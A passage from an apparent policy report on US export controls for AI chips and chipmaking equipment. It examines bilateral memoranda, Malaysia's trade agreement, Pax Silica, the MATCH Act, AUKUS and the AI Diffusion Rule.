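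Most of the other passages on export controls describe work that Armenia would mostly do. The governments intend to strengthen controls, to "define, identify and prevent diversion" of AI resources, and to tell American companies about Armenia's existing safeguards. They state that the memorandum creates no "rights or obligations under international or domestic law". It runs for one year, and they expect it to continue for three more periods unless one side gives 60 days' notice. They consult each other if they disagree about what a phrase means.

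Within a week of the signing, Armenia's minister of high-tech industry, Mkhitar Hayrapetyan, told an interviewer that "simplified and accelerated export mechanisms" were coming for products from Armenia, according to ARKA's *Armenia becomes US strategic partner in semiconductor industry*. The memorandum contains no such mechanism. Armenia's difficulty with US chip controls is also mainly in bringing goods and know-how into the country, not in exporting its own products.

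In May 2026 the two countries adopted a broader charter, set out in the Embassy of Armenia to the United States' *Charter on Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026). They call it the framework for carrying out the earlier memorandum, so the goal of a better status presumably survives, although they did not repeat it. On export controls they plan more "discussions on best practices" and closer work against diversion. In Armenia's Ministry of High-Tech Industry's *Mkhitar Hayrapetyan Meets with US Chargé d’Affaires David Allen*, Hayrapetyan continues to ask for a more favourable status, calling it a "logical and natural continuation" of the partnership, which suggests that Armenia does not yet have it.

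Yervant Zorian, an engineer at Synopsys, described the same gap in Armenpress' *Dr. Yervant Zorian praises bilateral agreements*. He welcomed Washington's decision to let Nvidia chips go to Firebird, a company building a data centre in Armenia. But he said that different rules cover microelectronics, and that American firms still could not give their Armenian branches many advanced technologies. He hoped the memorandum would help with that too. Sending design tools to those branches would require a separate American decision, as Firebird's chips did.

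### The European Union: security first, then help

The *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (European Commission, 2025), which the United States and the EU issued on 21 August 2025, puts EU security requirements before American help with exports. The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also plans to adopt security requirements "in line with those of the United States", so that the technology does not leak to "destinations of concern". The United States "will endeavour to facilitate such exports once such ...".

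The United States promises only to "endeavour", or try, so it could keep this promise even if chips were exported no faster. "Facilitate" could mean anything from a phone call to a new licence exception. The two sides also left open who decides when the requirements are in place. The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, says the framework is not legally binding and its terms could still change (GMF, 2025).

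Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* interpreted the last sentence as suggesting that the United States would withhold the chips until Europe improved its safeguards. Under that interpretation, the EU would have agreed to be worse off, because the AI Diffusion Rule was not being enforced and exporters needed no licence on grounds of destination to send AI chips to EU member states. American officials therefore had few European applications to facilitate.

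The EU probably wanted protection against the return of something like that rule, which had put some member states in the first tier and others in the second. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that this was "one of the first issues" he raised in the talks. American officials told him that they wanted the chips to stay in Europe, and he replied that European buyers were ready for such guardrails.

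Such commitments are harder for the EU to deliver than for a single country. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that member states keep the authority to develop and enforce their own export controls, even though the EU has moved towards a standard list of controlled goods. The Commission can therefore plan common security requirements, but national officials would have to apply most of them. The negotiators used the word "streamlining" in the joint statement when referring to sanitary certificates for pork and dairy products.

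### The Technology Prosperity Deals

The Technology Prosperity Deals are agreements on science and technology that the White House began signing in September 2025, first with Britain. They cover AI and other subjects such as fusion, quantum computing and space.

In the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, signed on 28 October 2025, Japan and the United States plan to promote exports "across our full AI stack", meaning everything from chips to finished applications. They also commit themselves to "rigorous enforcement of existing protection measures" and acknowledge the importance of strengthening them. They do not mention making American licences easier to get. Onoda Kimi, Japan's minister for science and technology policy, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed the memorandum,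 but Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and BIS run the two countries' licensing systems.

The White House's summary of the South Korean deal, *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea*, follows the same pattern, with coordinated AI exports and stronger "technology protections and enforcement". It also includes a promise to cut red tape, but this concerns the burdens on technology companies and app platforms over how they may host data. Korean regulators would presumably ease those burdens, and American cloud companies might gain the most.

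Sweden's deal of May 2026 comes closer to a streamlining clause. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the two governments intend to set up a dialogue on technology transfer and on "reducing regulatory friction where possible". But that language appears in the part on defence innovation, and the State Department licenses most American weapons technology under rules separate from those for AI chips. On AI, the governments plan to spread "trusted technology stacks", including through export financing for third countries. They also state that the memorandum "does not authorize any transfer of classified, controlled, or proprietary information", so a Swedish company cannot treat it as a permit.

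The agreement also leaves Sweden's obligations under present and future EU law unchanged. A Joint Committee will oversee the work once the governments have decided who sits on it. Either side can leave by giving 180 days' notice. Japan's deal has a similar exit clause, and neither deal creates legally binding obligations.

### Malaysia: "shall" on one side, "may" on the other

In the trade agreement that Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, the governments call themselves "Parties" instead of "Participants" and write "shall" throughout. Article 5.2 is the section on export controls, and its full text is in the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

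The text lists Malaysia's duties first. Malaysia "shall", through its own regulatory process, cooperate on trade in sensitive technology and "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". It must also ensure that Malaysian companies do not "backfill" those controls by supplying customers that American firms have had to refuse. A second paragraph requires it to cooperate, consistently with its own law, towards restricting its nationals' dealings with organisations on the Entity List and on US sanctions lists. A third requires it to explore a system for screening foreign investment.

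Under the paragraph on US commitments, if the United States determines that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may take such cooperation into account in administering its domestic laws and regulations" on export controls and investment. The United States does not have to act even if it makes that determination. BIS could already consider a buyer country's behaviour when reviewing a licence application, so the paragraph gives officials no new power. The next article does require the United States to "streamline and enhance" trade, but only in defence goods.

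Malaysia's trade ministry has played down its side of the exchange. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) says Article 5.2 "merely states" that the two countries will cooperate, subject to Malaysian law and the country's Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The words "through its domestic regulatory process" support the point about Malaysian law. They let Malaysia choose its own procedure, but it still has to meet the commitment to "align with all", which is much stronger than cooperation and covers American controls that Malaysia had no part in writing.

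It is unclear how much this would change Malaysian practice, because Malaysia had already begun requiring permits to export high-performance American AI chips in July 2025, three months before the signing. Badrul Hisham (2025), in *Strengthening Strategic Trade Governance in the Semiconductor Age*, explains that officials used a section of the 2010 Act that lets them control items missing from the regular list. She thinks the agreement complements that Act, and urges Malaysia to train more people who can classify chips by total processing performance and performance density.

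It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Under Article 7.2, it takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. Neither the signed text nor the answers that the Malaysian ministry published a week later give a date. Malaysia's obligations under the clauses that say "shall" begin only when the agreement takes effect. Until then, under international law, a country that has signed an agreement is expected not to defeat its purpose, but that is much less than a duty to align with every American control.

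Even in force, the agreement would be weakly enforced. It creates no tribunal. A party that thinks the other has failed to comply should seek consultations "when practicable" and may then act under its own law, which for the United States could mean raising tariffs. Malaysia has much less leverage, and because Article 5.2 leaves US action optional, Malaysia could hardly show that the United States had breached it. Either party can withdraw on 180 days' notice.

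### Why a signature leaves the rules where they were

BIS officials use the EAR to decide whether a shipment needs a licence, and only a new rule changes the EAR. BIS publishes such rules in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. A memorandum between two governments is not part of that process. The United States could use one to promise that BIS will publish a certain rule by a certain date, but none of these texts contains such a promise. It would have been odd in the Technology Prosperity Deals, since the White House science office cannot issue export rules.

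A promise from the president also has to go through BIS rulemaking. In December 2025 Trump announced on social media that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and mentioned only "conditions that allow for continued strong national security". Nothing changed for exporters until 15 January 2026, when the BIS rule on case-by-case review took effect. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the conditions officials added. Exporters had to certify that the chip was in sufficient supply in the United States and that making it for China would not take factory capacity from American customers. A US laboratory also had to test the product before export.

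That was a promise the president plainly wanted to keep, and BIS carried it out within weeks. A clause in which officials have agreed to "work towards" something lacks that backing, and nobody outside the government can enforce it. A company refused a licence cannot sue under the memorandum in an American court, because the governments wrote that it creates no rights. A binding agreement would probably not help the company either, because the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that even a ratified treaty does not automatically become law that American courts can enforce.

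The clause does not bind Congress. A president cannot use an executive agreement to repeal a statute or to stop Congress from passing one that forbids the promised easing of controls. Future presidents are almost as free, since they can let a memorandum lapse, give notice to end it, or leave it in place and ignore it.

A partner government also cannot use the clause to obtain a particular licence. The agencies review an application from a named exporter to send a stated quantity to a named buyer. The clause specifies none of these, and the partner government is not a party to the application. Even if Commerce, State, Defense and Energy all accepted that Armenia deserves a better status, they could still refuse a shipment to an Armenian company over doubts about the company's ownership without contradicting the memorandum.

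### What officials can do with a clause

Because licensing officials have wide discretion, a document without legal force can still affect their decisions. The Armenian memorandum, for example, gives the two governments an agreed reason to review Armenia's position. Before BIS moves a country to a better group, somebody has to study its export laws, customs service and record on diversion. BIS could do this unprompted, but a signed text gives an embassy grounds to raise the subject at every meeting and helps a busy official justify spending time on it.

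An interagency working group of the United Arab Emirates and the United States met on 26 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the two sides agreed to "deepen technical exchanges" on how to carry out export controls and investment screening. The Americans acknowledged progress by G42, an Emirati AI company, on a data centre environment designed to meet US requirements. They also restated their commitment to continued Emirati access to American chips, with "demonstrable security compliance". Meetings like this let American officials tell the partner what evidence would satisfy them, so the partner can produce it before an application arrives.

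Some of the most useful evidence a partner government can share is about buyers. BIS rarely inspects a buyer before licensing, so it relies heavily on the exporter's documents. A partner government can look up who owns a new data-centre company, whether it has the electricity to run the chips it ordered, and whether its directors also run a trading firm in Shenzhen. Malaysia's permits could show where American AI chips go when they leave the country. However, partner officials may hesitate to hand over such records unless the agreement or a later arrangement covers confidential business information.

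A named contact point can also save time, because the 90-day clock on a licence stops while BIS waits for assurances from the buyer's government. A request sent to a general address at a foreign ministry may sit there for weeks, while an official who expects it and knows which colleague can sign might answer in two days. The Armenian memorandum provides for such contacts.

A clause can also help an official argue for approval. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, confirmed in Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* that the State Department helps review every licence for advanced chips. If the department negotiated the clause, its representative has a reason to argue for the partner and can remind the other departments that the president signed it. This may not persuade the Defense Department's representative,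 but many applications are close calls, and a reviewer who objects has to give a reason.

Carrying out a streamlining clause takes staff. CSIS reports that BIS has sharply reduced its officials' contact with foreign governments, restricted travel to meetings of the Wassenaar Arrangement and lost experts who had negotiated earlier agreements on chip equipment. If the same few people must run a dozen working groups and also decide licence applications, the promised consultations could slow licensing.

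### The same clause in three countries

Suppose that in late November 2026 the United States signs identical memoranda with Germany, Malaysia and Jordan. The operative sentence reads: "The United States intends to facilitate exports of advanced AI chips to its partner, consistent with its laws." In each country, a locally owned data-centre company has ordered 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

| Partner | Licence needed the day before signature | Licence needed the day after | What officials could do that week | What would remove the requirement |
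|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No | No | Very little, since there is no application | There is no requirement to remove |
| Malaysia | Yes, because the buyer is Malaysian-owned | Yes | Move the application up the queue; ask Malaysian officials about the buyer | A BIS rule taking Malaysia off the list or exempting approved buyers |
| Jordan | Yes | Yes | Move the application up the queue; ask Jordanian officials about the buyer | A BIS rule moving Jordan to a better group or approving the buyer in advance |

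The German company gains nothing when the agreement is signed, because Germany is in group A:5 and the order could already go ahead. The clause also does not loosen the rules on Chinese-owned buyers or rented computing. Germany may benefit later, when BIS next drafts a rule that sorts countries into levels and German diplomats can ask how it fits with an intention to facilitate exports.

An American company building a data centre in Johor is already exempt from the licence requirement, so the memorandum changes nothing for it, but a Malaysian-owned company doing the same needs a licence. Malaysia's government could use the working group to ask for the arrangement the UAE has. Under that arrangement, as Holland & Knight describes it, BIS generally requires a licence but exempts transactions that involve only certain preapproved companies. The request would be modest and has a recent precedent,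 but BIS would have to write the exemption into a rule.

Jordan's order needs a licence whether or not the buyer is American-owned. Officials already lean towards approving applications for Jordan, so the memorandum can hardly improve the odds, but it might shorten the wait, which many technology companies put at more than six months. A Jordanian official who can vouch for the buyer and a BIS manager with instructions to deal with the file could make a difference to a company paying rent on an empty building. Without those instructions, the application would move no faster.

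Malaysia's experience shows that a streamlining clause gives a country little protection. When Malaysia signed Article 5.2 in October 2025, exporters needed no licence to send AI chips to an ordinary Malaysian buyer. BIS imposed a licence requirement thirteen months later. Malaysia could not call this a violation, because the United States had promised only that it "may" take cooperation into account. Malaysian buyers might reasonably conclude that their position depends on BIS's opinion of the diversion risk, which they can influence, and hardly at all on the clause's wording.

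### Pax Silica: many signatures on one declaration

The State Department has also tried a single text for many partners. Helberg launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to bring friendly governments together on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The first seven signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, counts 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 countries that had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. The European Commission had signed for the EU by June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

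In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the governments write that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of technology that is shaping the AI economy. They use the same verb as in the EU statement, but with a broader object and no stated condition. They do not define a trusted partner or say that signing makes a country one. On controls, they "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies". The word "respective" means that each government keeps its own controls, and the United States does not ask for the alignment that it wrote into the Malaysian agreement.

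Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies and is mainly meant to send a signal. That signal was incomplete at the start because two of the most important places in the chip supply chain, the Netherlands (home of ASML) and Taiwan (home of TSMC), took part as partners without signing, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). The Atlantic Council thinks Washington chose members for what they could contribute, such as Gulf capital, Australian minerals or Indian engineers. This is more flexible than sorting countries by trust, but it also means a licensing officer can learn little from membership about whether a country can keep chips from being diverted.

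#### The concierge and the shipping platform

In February 2026 the State Department started a pilot "concierge" to help Pax Silica partners buy American AI products (Edwards, 2026, *State Department Launches AI Export 'Concierge' Pilot for Pax Silica Partners*). The concierge could help a ministry that has never bought a data centre by identifying suppliers and explaining which licence the seller will need. However, the State Department cannot issue that licence or move an application up the queue at BIS. Faster review comes from the Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program, and the Atlantic Council complains that the State Department refers to that programme without properly connecting its own work to it.

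The second service is a planned credentialing system for shipments. On 12 August 2026, the State Department announced that it would seek, with Congress, to commit up to $50 million in foreign aid to the system. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* quotes the announcement, which describes a "credentialing and provenance platform" that speeds up the shipping of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. The first trial will be with Panama's ports and customs offices. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* calls this pilot "Pax Pass" and counts it among the initiative's few tangible results so far.

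Such a platform could help customs officers release a crate sooner by giving them a reliable record of where it came from and who had handled it, but the exporter would still need a BIS licence before shipping it. Panama is also a better test for ores and heavy machinery than for AI chips, which are light and expensive and usually travel by air. The records might eventually matter more to licensing than the faster shipping does, because BIS would have better grounds for approving a consignment if it could see that earlier ones to the same buyer had arrived and stayed there. So far the State Department has not said that BIS would use the data that way.

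#### India's addendum

India signed the declaration in February 2026, during the AI summit in New Delhi, and at the same time agreed a bilateral addendum, the AI Opportunity Partnership. Raja Mohan, in *India and the United States*, considers this a turning point. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had put India in its second tier and capped Indian imports of GPUs, and he argues that Trump was reversing that policy by "effectively upgrading India" through closer cooperation.

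Politically that may be right, since the two countries had spent 2025 quarrelling over tariffs and Pakistan, but it overstates the addendum's effect on the licensing rules. BIS had stopped enforcing the caps for every country nine months earlier, and it had moved India into group A:5, with the closest partners, in 2018. An exporter sending H100s to an Indian company needed no licence on grounds of destination in January 2026 or in March. India was in the same position as Germany in the worked example. It gained an assurance, a channel for raising problems, and a better claim on Washington's attention if someone proposes tiers again.

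#### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed a second text in San Francisco: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The EU did not sign. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration with the State Department's introduction. The declaration is mostly about protection. In it, the ten governments define "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" and call safeguarding them "a shared endeavor".

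The governments' definition of sensitive technologies covers goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. An item qualifies if, for example, its theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage". The definition sets no technical thresholds, so a customs officer in Singapore could not use it to decide whether to stop a box of chips, as she could with the limits in category 3A090. The governments also did not repeat the December promise to "endeavor to provide access", though in the preamble they recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies".

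They resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposes five. Four would deal with policy frameworks, the adoption of AI in key industries, supply-chain cooperation and security. The fifth, on "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", is the most likely to produce something like a streamlined control. In law, a safe harbour is a set of conditions that protects anyone who meets them. For exports, it might exempt a shipment from some further check if it went through an approved port with approved records. The State Department has not said whether it intends this, and BIS would have to write any such relief into the EAR.

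VOA (2026) notes that the signing came days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings. On 19 November, four days after Singapore signed the declaration, BIS began requiring licences for AI chips going to many buyers in Singapore. Israel had signed both texts, but its chip designers could not qualify as "authorised" under the same rule. Holland & Knight say BIS reserves that status for firms based in A:1 and A:5 countries and Taiwan. Israeli designers that BIS had not already approved individually faced immediate disruption. The United States had broken no undertaking to either country, because the ten governments had not promised to consult one another before changing their export controls.

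## Easier trade in return for matching controls: Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and others

The arrangements on chipmaking equipment are closer to a trade than the San Francisco Declaration, in which no government made a specific concession in return for another. A partner adopts controls like those of the United States, and BIS stops applying its own controls to what companies sell from that partner's territory. The partner does not get more chips in return. Its companies still need licences for sensitive sales to China, but they apply to their own government instead of the US government.

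### Japan and the Netherlands, 2023 and 2024

When BIS restricted chipmaking machines for China in October 2022, American toolmakers lost sales that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still make. US officials had handled earlier cases one at a time. During Trump's first term, for example, Washington could not block the sale of an ASML EUV scanner to a Chinese customer because the machine contained too little American technology. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the scanner never shipped, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X.

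In January 2023, press reports said that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment. The governments never published a text, and each ally carried it out under its own law. Japan required licences for 23 types of equipment under its 1949 foreign exchange and trade act. The Netherlands issued a regulation under an article of the EU's export control law that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security reasons. The two governments announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan began enforcing its rules only in July and the Netherlands in September. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* shows the effect of this delay. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023, mostly from those two countries.

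The clearest case of this exchange concerned two ASML machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. They are immersion scanners, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water and are less advanced than EUV machines. In October 2023 BIS claimed control over exports of these machines to advanced Chinese factories, even if the machines contained only a trace of controlled American content. It waived the claim for any exporting country that controlled the machines itself. The Dutch government did so in September 2024, and ASML told its shareholders that it would now apply for export licences in The Hague. Amuse on X takes this as proof that flexible bargaining works. But the change took eleven months, and the Dutch government acted only after BIS had asserted its own jurisdiction.

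### The December 2024 equipment rule

BIS extended this approach to many more machines in December 2024, with the two new foreign direct product rules mentioned earlier. Under these rules, a chipmaking machine made anywhere can come under US controls if it contains even one chip made with American equipment. Since nearly every chip is made that way, the rules could reach nearly every chipmaking machine. One rule covers the most advanced tools and applies to all of China and the other D:5 countries. The other covers a much longer list of tools but applies only to particular Chinese factories and companies.

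BIS then exempted machines exported from countries with equivalent controls. A country's controls are equivalent if it has the machines on its own control list and reviews licence applications under the same policy as BIS. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* counts 33 exempt countries, including Japan, Britain, Australia and most of the EU. Many of them make few such machines, so they lost little by qualifying for the exemption.

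The exemption depends on which country the machine is exported from, not on who made it. The table shows which government would license the sale of the same kind of advanced deposition tool to a Chinese factory.

| Maker | Tool leaves from | Who licenses the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials (US) | California | BIS |
| Applied Materials (US) | Malaysia | BIS |
| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Japan | Japan's trade ministry |
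| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Singapore | BIS |
| SEMES (South Korea) | South Korea | BIS, plus any Korean requirement |

American companies had been moving production abroad partly to keep selling to China, and ASML threatened in early 2024 to leave the Netherlands. The 2024 rule gives both less reason to move, because a company that moves its factory to a country without equivalent controls becomes subject to BIS's controls again.

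South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not exempt, although all matter to the equipment industry. US officials told CSIS that they meant this as an incentive for Seoul to join the understanding with Japan and the Netherlands. The exchange gives a government control over its own licensing, but some governments may not want that responsibility. CSIS suspects that the incentive may not work because the South Korean government might prefer to have the United States impose the rule. Seoul can tell Beijing that it had no choice if BIS blocks a sale by SEMES, but blocking the same sale under South Korean law would give China a reason to retaliate against South Korea.

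ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* finds that BIS has not substantively updated its equipment controls since December 2024. The exemption therefore still appears to cover the same 33 countries and to exclude South Korea.

### What allies can do under their own laws

Even the exempt countries control less than the United States does. CSIS's study of allied law compares American powers with those of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. All of them can put goods on a control list without waiting for an international body, and the Netherlands and Japan did so in 2023. Adding an item through the Wassenaar Arrangement can take up to three years, and members may not direct its lists at a single country.

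Most of the other American powers have no close equivalent among the allies. No ally has anything like the foreign direct product rule. EU countries have no counterpart to the Entity List, so they must use sanctions law to restrict a particular company. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can list companies, but more narrowly. Japan's list covers organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or to certain military uses. Taiwan went further in June 2025, after CSIS's study appeared, by listing Huawei and SMIC.

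Allies also have little power over what their citizens do abroad. BIS requires Americans to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if they use no American goods. It justifies this by treating such work as possible support for weapons of mass destruction. The allies have similar rules for those weapons but do not treat servicing a chip factory as support for them. A separate South Korean law lets the government stop companies from transferring certain industrial technology, to protect Korean competitiveness.

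These gaps let companies comply with a control while defeating its purpose. In 2019 Japan required individual licences for hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their subsidiaries in South Korea, and Japan had no rule covering goods made abroad with its technology. An ASML or Tokyo Electron subsidiary could in principle make equipment abroad in the same way, which is one reason BIS keeps its own rule in force outside the exempt countries.

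The Dutch and Japanese governments used powers they already had, which suggests that they could have acted sooner. CSIS attributes the gap to weak enforcement and reluctance as well as to the law. Chinese officials have encouraged that reluctance by warning of consequences. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a coordination problem in which restrictions work only if everyone adopts them, but no country wants to be the first to give up Chinese sales.

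### Congress sets a deadline: the MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties have concluded that allies are moving too slowly, and in April 2026 they introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Its sponsors mainly object to unequal treatment. Senator Pete Ricketts argues in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that weaker allied restrictions put American companies last.

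Servicing is the best example. Scanners and etching machines need constant maintenance, and US rules bar American toolmakers from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories. ChinaTalk notes that ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, even for machines they can no longer sell there. A Chinese factory can therefore keep its foreign machines running while it waits for domestic replacements.

Under the bill as introduced, which appears in US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), the exchange would work as follows:

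1. Commerce and State identify the equipment and factories to be covered within 60 days, while negotiating with countries that make such equipment.
2. After 150 days, they either certify that all those countries have adopted the required controls or give Congress a list of those that have not. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
3. They impose US controls on equipment exported from the countries on the list.
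4. If one of those countries later adopts the controls, they may lift the American ones. If it then weakens its controls, they must reimpose them.

As in Malaysia's trade agreement, the wording favours tightening, because officials "may" ease the controls but "shall" restore them. The required controls are also broader than the countrywide controls of 2024, which started at about the level of ASML's NXT:2000i. They would include every immersion scanner, so the Dutch government could lose its exemption if it continued to license an NXT:1980i to an older Chinese factory.

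The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. Its sponsors then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last committee chairman whose consent they needed agreed on 3 December 2026. The negotiators softened one provision, so that foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. The bill is not yet law. If the president signs it before the new year, allies would have until about the end of May 2027, or the end of August with the extension.

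Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands was focused on making sure the MATCH Act does not pass (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The EU has also objected, and the Dutch prime minister plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. ASML expects about 20% of this year's sales to come from China, down from 29.1% in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines.

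Amuse on X objects on different grounds. Existing law directs the president to seek allied controls consistent with American ones "to the extent possible", which lets him accept a partial match in return for something else. The bill would remove much of that freedom. The objection has some force, but that freedom has not yet closed the servicing gap, four years after BIS closed it for American companies. A fixed deadline would probably produce more matching controls than persuasion has. It would also make the exchange feel less voluntary to the Dutch, and no rule can compel their cooperation on inspections and intelligence.

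### The exception for countries with equivalent controls

BIS also eases US exports to partners that adopt matching controls. In September 2024 it began requiring licences for several new technologies, including certain quantum computers, some chipmaking tools, and the know-how for gate-all-around transistors, which the newest chips use. Russia could have blocked adding these to the Wassenaar lists, so like-minded governments agreed to control them nationally. CSIS calls this informal approach "Wassenaar minus one".

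The new requirements applied to nearly every destination, including close allies. BIS paired them with a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, which lets exporters send an item without a licence to a country that has imposed an equivalent control on that item. BIS publishes a table of the countries that qualify for each item, and a country can qualify for quantum computers but not for a chipmaking tool.

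For example, an American firm may want to send a controlled part for a quantum computer to a laboratory in Japan. If Japan does not control the part, the laboratory could send it on to China without asking the Japanese government, so BIS wants to review the first shipment. Once Japan controls the part, a Japanese official will review any onward sale, and the American review adds little.

This is the most transparent version of the exchange, because a government can see which items are missing and qualify for them one by one, without a summit or a memorandum. BIS still decides alone whether a foreign control is equivalent, and it can change the table. The exception does not cover AI chips in category 3A090, so it cannot exempt a country from the licence requirements that Jordan or Malaysia faces.

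### AUKUS: an exemption that Congress wrote

Australia and Britain have a stronger arrangement for weapons. In 2021 they formed AUKUS, a security partnership with the United States, mainly to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. American arms rules hindered the partnership because they required State Department licences for most transfers of defence technology, even between the three governments' own contractors.

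In December 2023 Congress amended the Arms Export Control Act to exempt Australia and Britain if the president certified that their export controls were comparable to American ones and that they had created a similar exemption for the United States. In April 2024 the State Department declined to certify them yet. By then Australia had passed a law making it a crime to give controlled defence technology to certain foreigners even inside Australia, and Britain was preparing its own exemption. The State Department certified both countries in August, and the exemption began on 1 September 2024.

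The exemption applies only if both sender and recipient are approved. Technologies on a published exclusion list, including certain missile technology, still need licences. Because the list is published, a company can check before shipping whether it needs a licence.

Unlike the AUKUS exemption, a streamlining clause for chips lacks congressional approval, a deadline for an official to decide whether the partner qualifies, and a published list of what remains restricted. The AUKUS partners also accepted more obligations than most chip buyers would. Australia changed its criminal law and accepted new restrictions on its researchers' work with foreign colleagues. The State Department can still narrow the exemption by adding to the excluded list by rule, but to abolish it, a president would need Congress or would have to find that an ally no longer met the conditions.

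The United States has offered the AUKUS exemption to only two countries, both among its closest intelligence partners, and only for defence trade, where governments are the main customers. AI chips go to private data centres whose tenants can change every month, so a similar statute for chips would need checks on use after delivery. The AUKUS exemption largely leaves those checks to each ally's own law.

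### The AI Diffusion Rule: chip quotas for alignment

The Biden administration tried to apply this exchange to AI chips themselves through the AI Diffusion Rule, which offered larger quotas to governments that aligned with American policy. The quotas were measured in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so dividing a quota by that figure gives the equivalent number of H100s.

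| Destination or buyer | Limit | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First tier: the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Britain | No national cap | No cap |
| Second tier: most other countries | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Second-tier country with a government-to-government arrangement | Double the national cap | 100,000 |
| Approved company in a second-tier country | About 5 billion TPP by the end of 2027 | 320,000 |
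| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer | 1,700 |
| Third tier: China, Russia and other embargoed countries | Presumption of denial | Almost none |

According to Barnes Richardson, a trade law firm, the small-order limit applied to a buyer's combined purchases from all exporters, so a buyer could not avoid it by using several suppliers. Orders within the limit did not count against the national cap. Large cloud companies from first-tier countries could apply for a single approval for all their foreign data centres if they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in first-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier.

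A second-tier government could double its quota by signing an arrangement with Washington. The White House said such arrangements would align the country's export controls, technology security and clean energy policies with those of the United States. Unlike the later memoranda, these arrangements specified what the partner would receive, an extra 50,000 chips, so a minister could plan a data centre around them. But the quota covered only about three years, and by the end of that period newer chips would have used it up much faster. A country could also gain more by persuading one of its companies to seek approval, since an approved company could receive several times as much.

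No exporter had to apply the national caps, because the Trump administration dropped enforcement of the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply with most of it.

Before BIS withdrew the rule in November 2026, the government considered asking countries for investment in the United States in exchange for chips. Kim notes in *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* that Commerce drafted a rule in March 2026 to require licences for nearly all AI chip exports worldwide. For transfers of more than 200,000 chips, recipient countries would have had to agree to build AI data centres in the United States. A country with excellent export controls but little money to invest would not have benefited from this condition. The rule BIS issued in November did not include the worldwide licence requirement.

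### Samsung and SK hynix: a standing permission withdrawn

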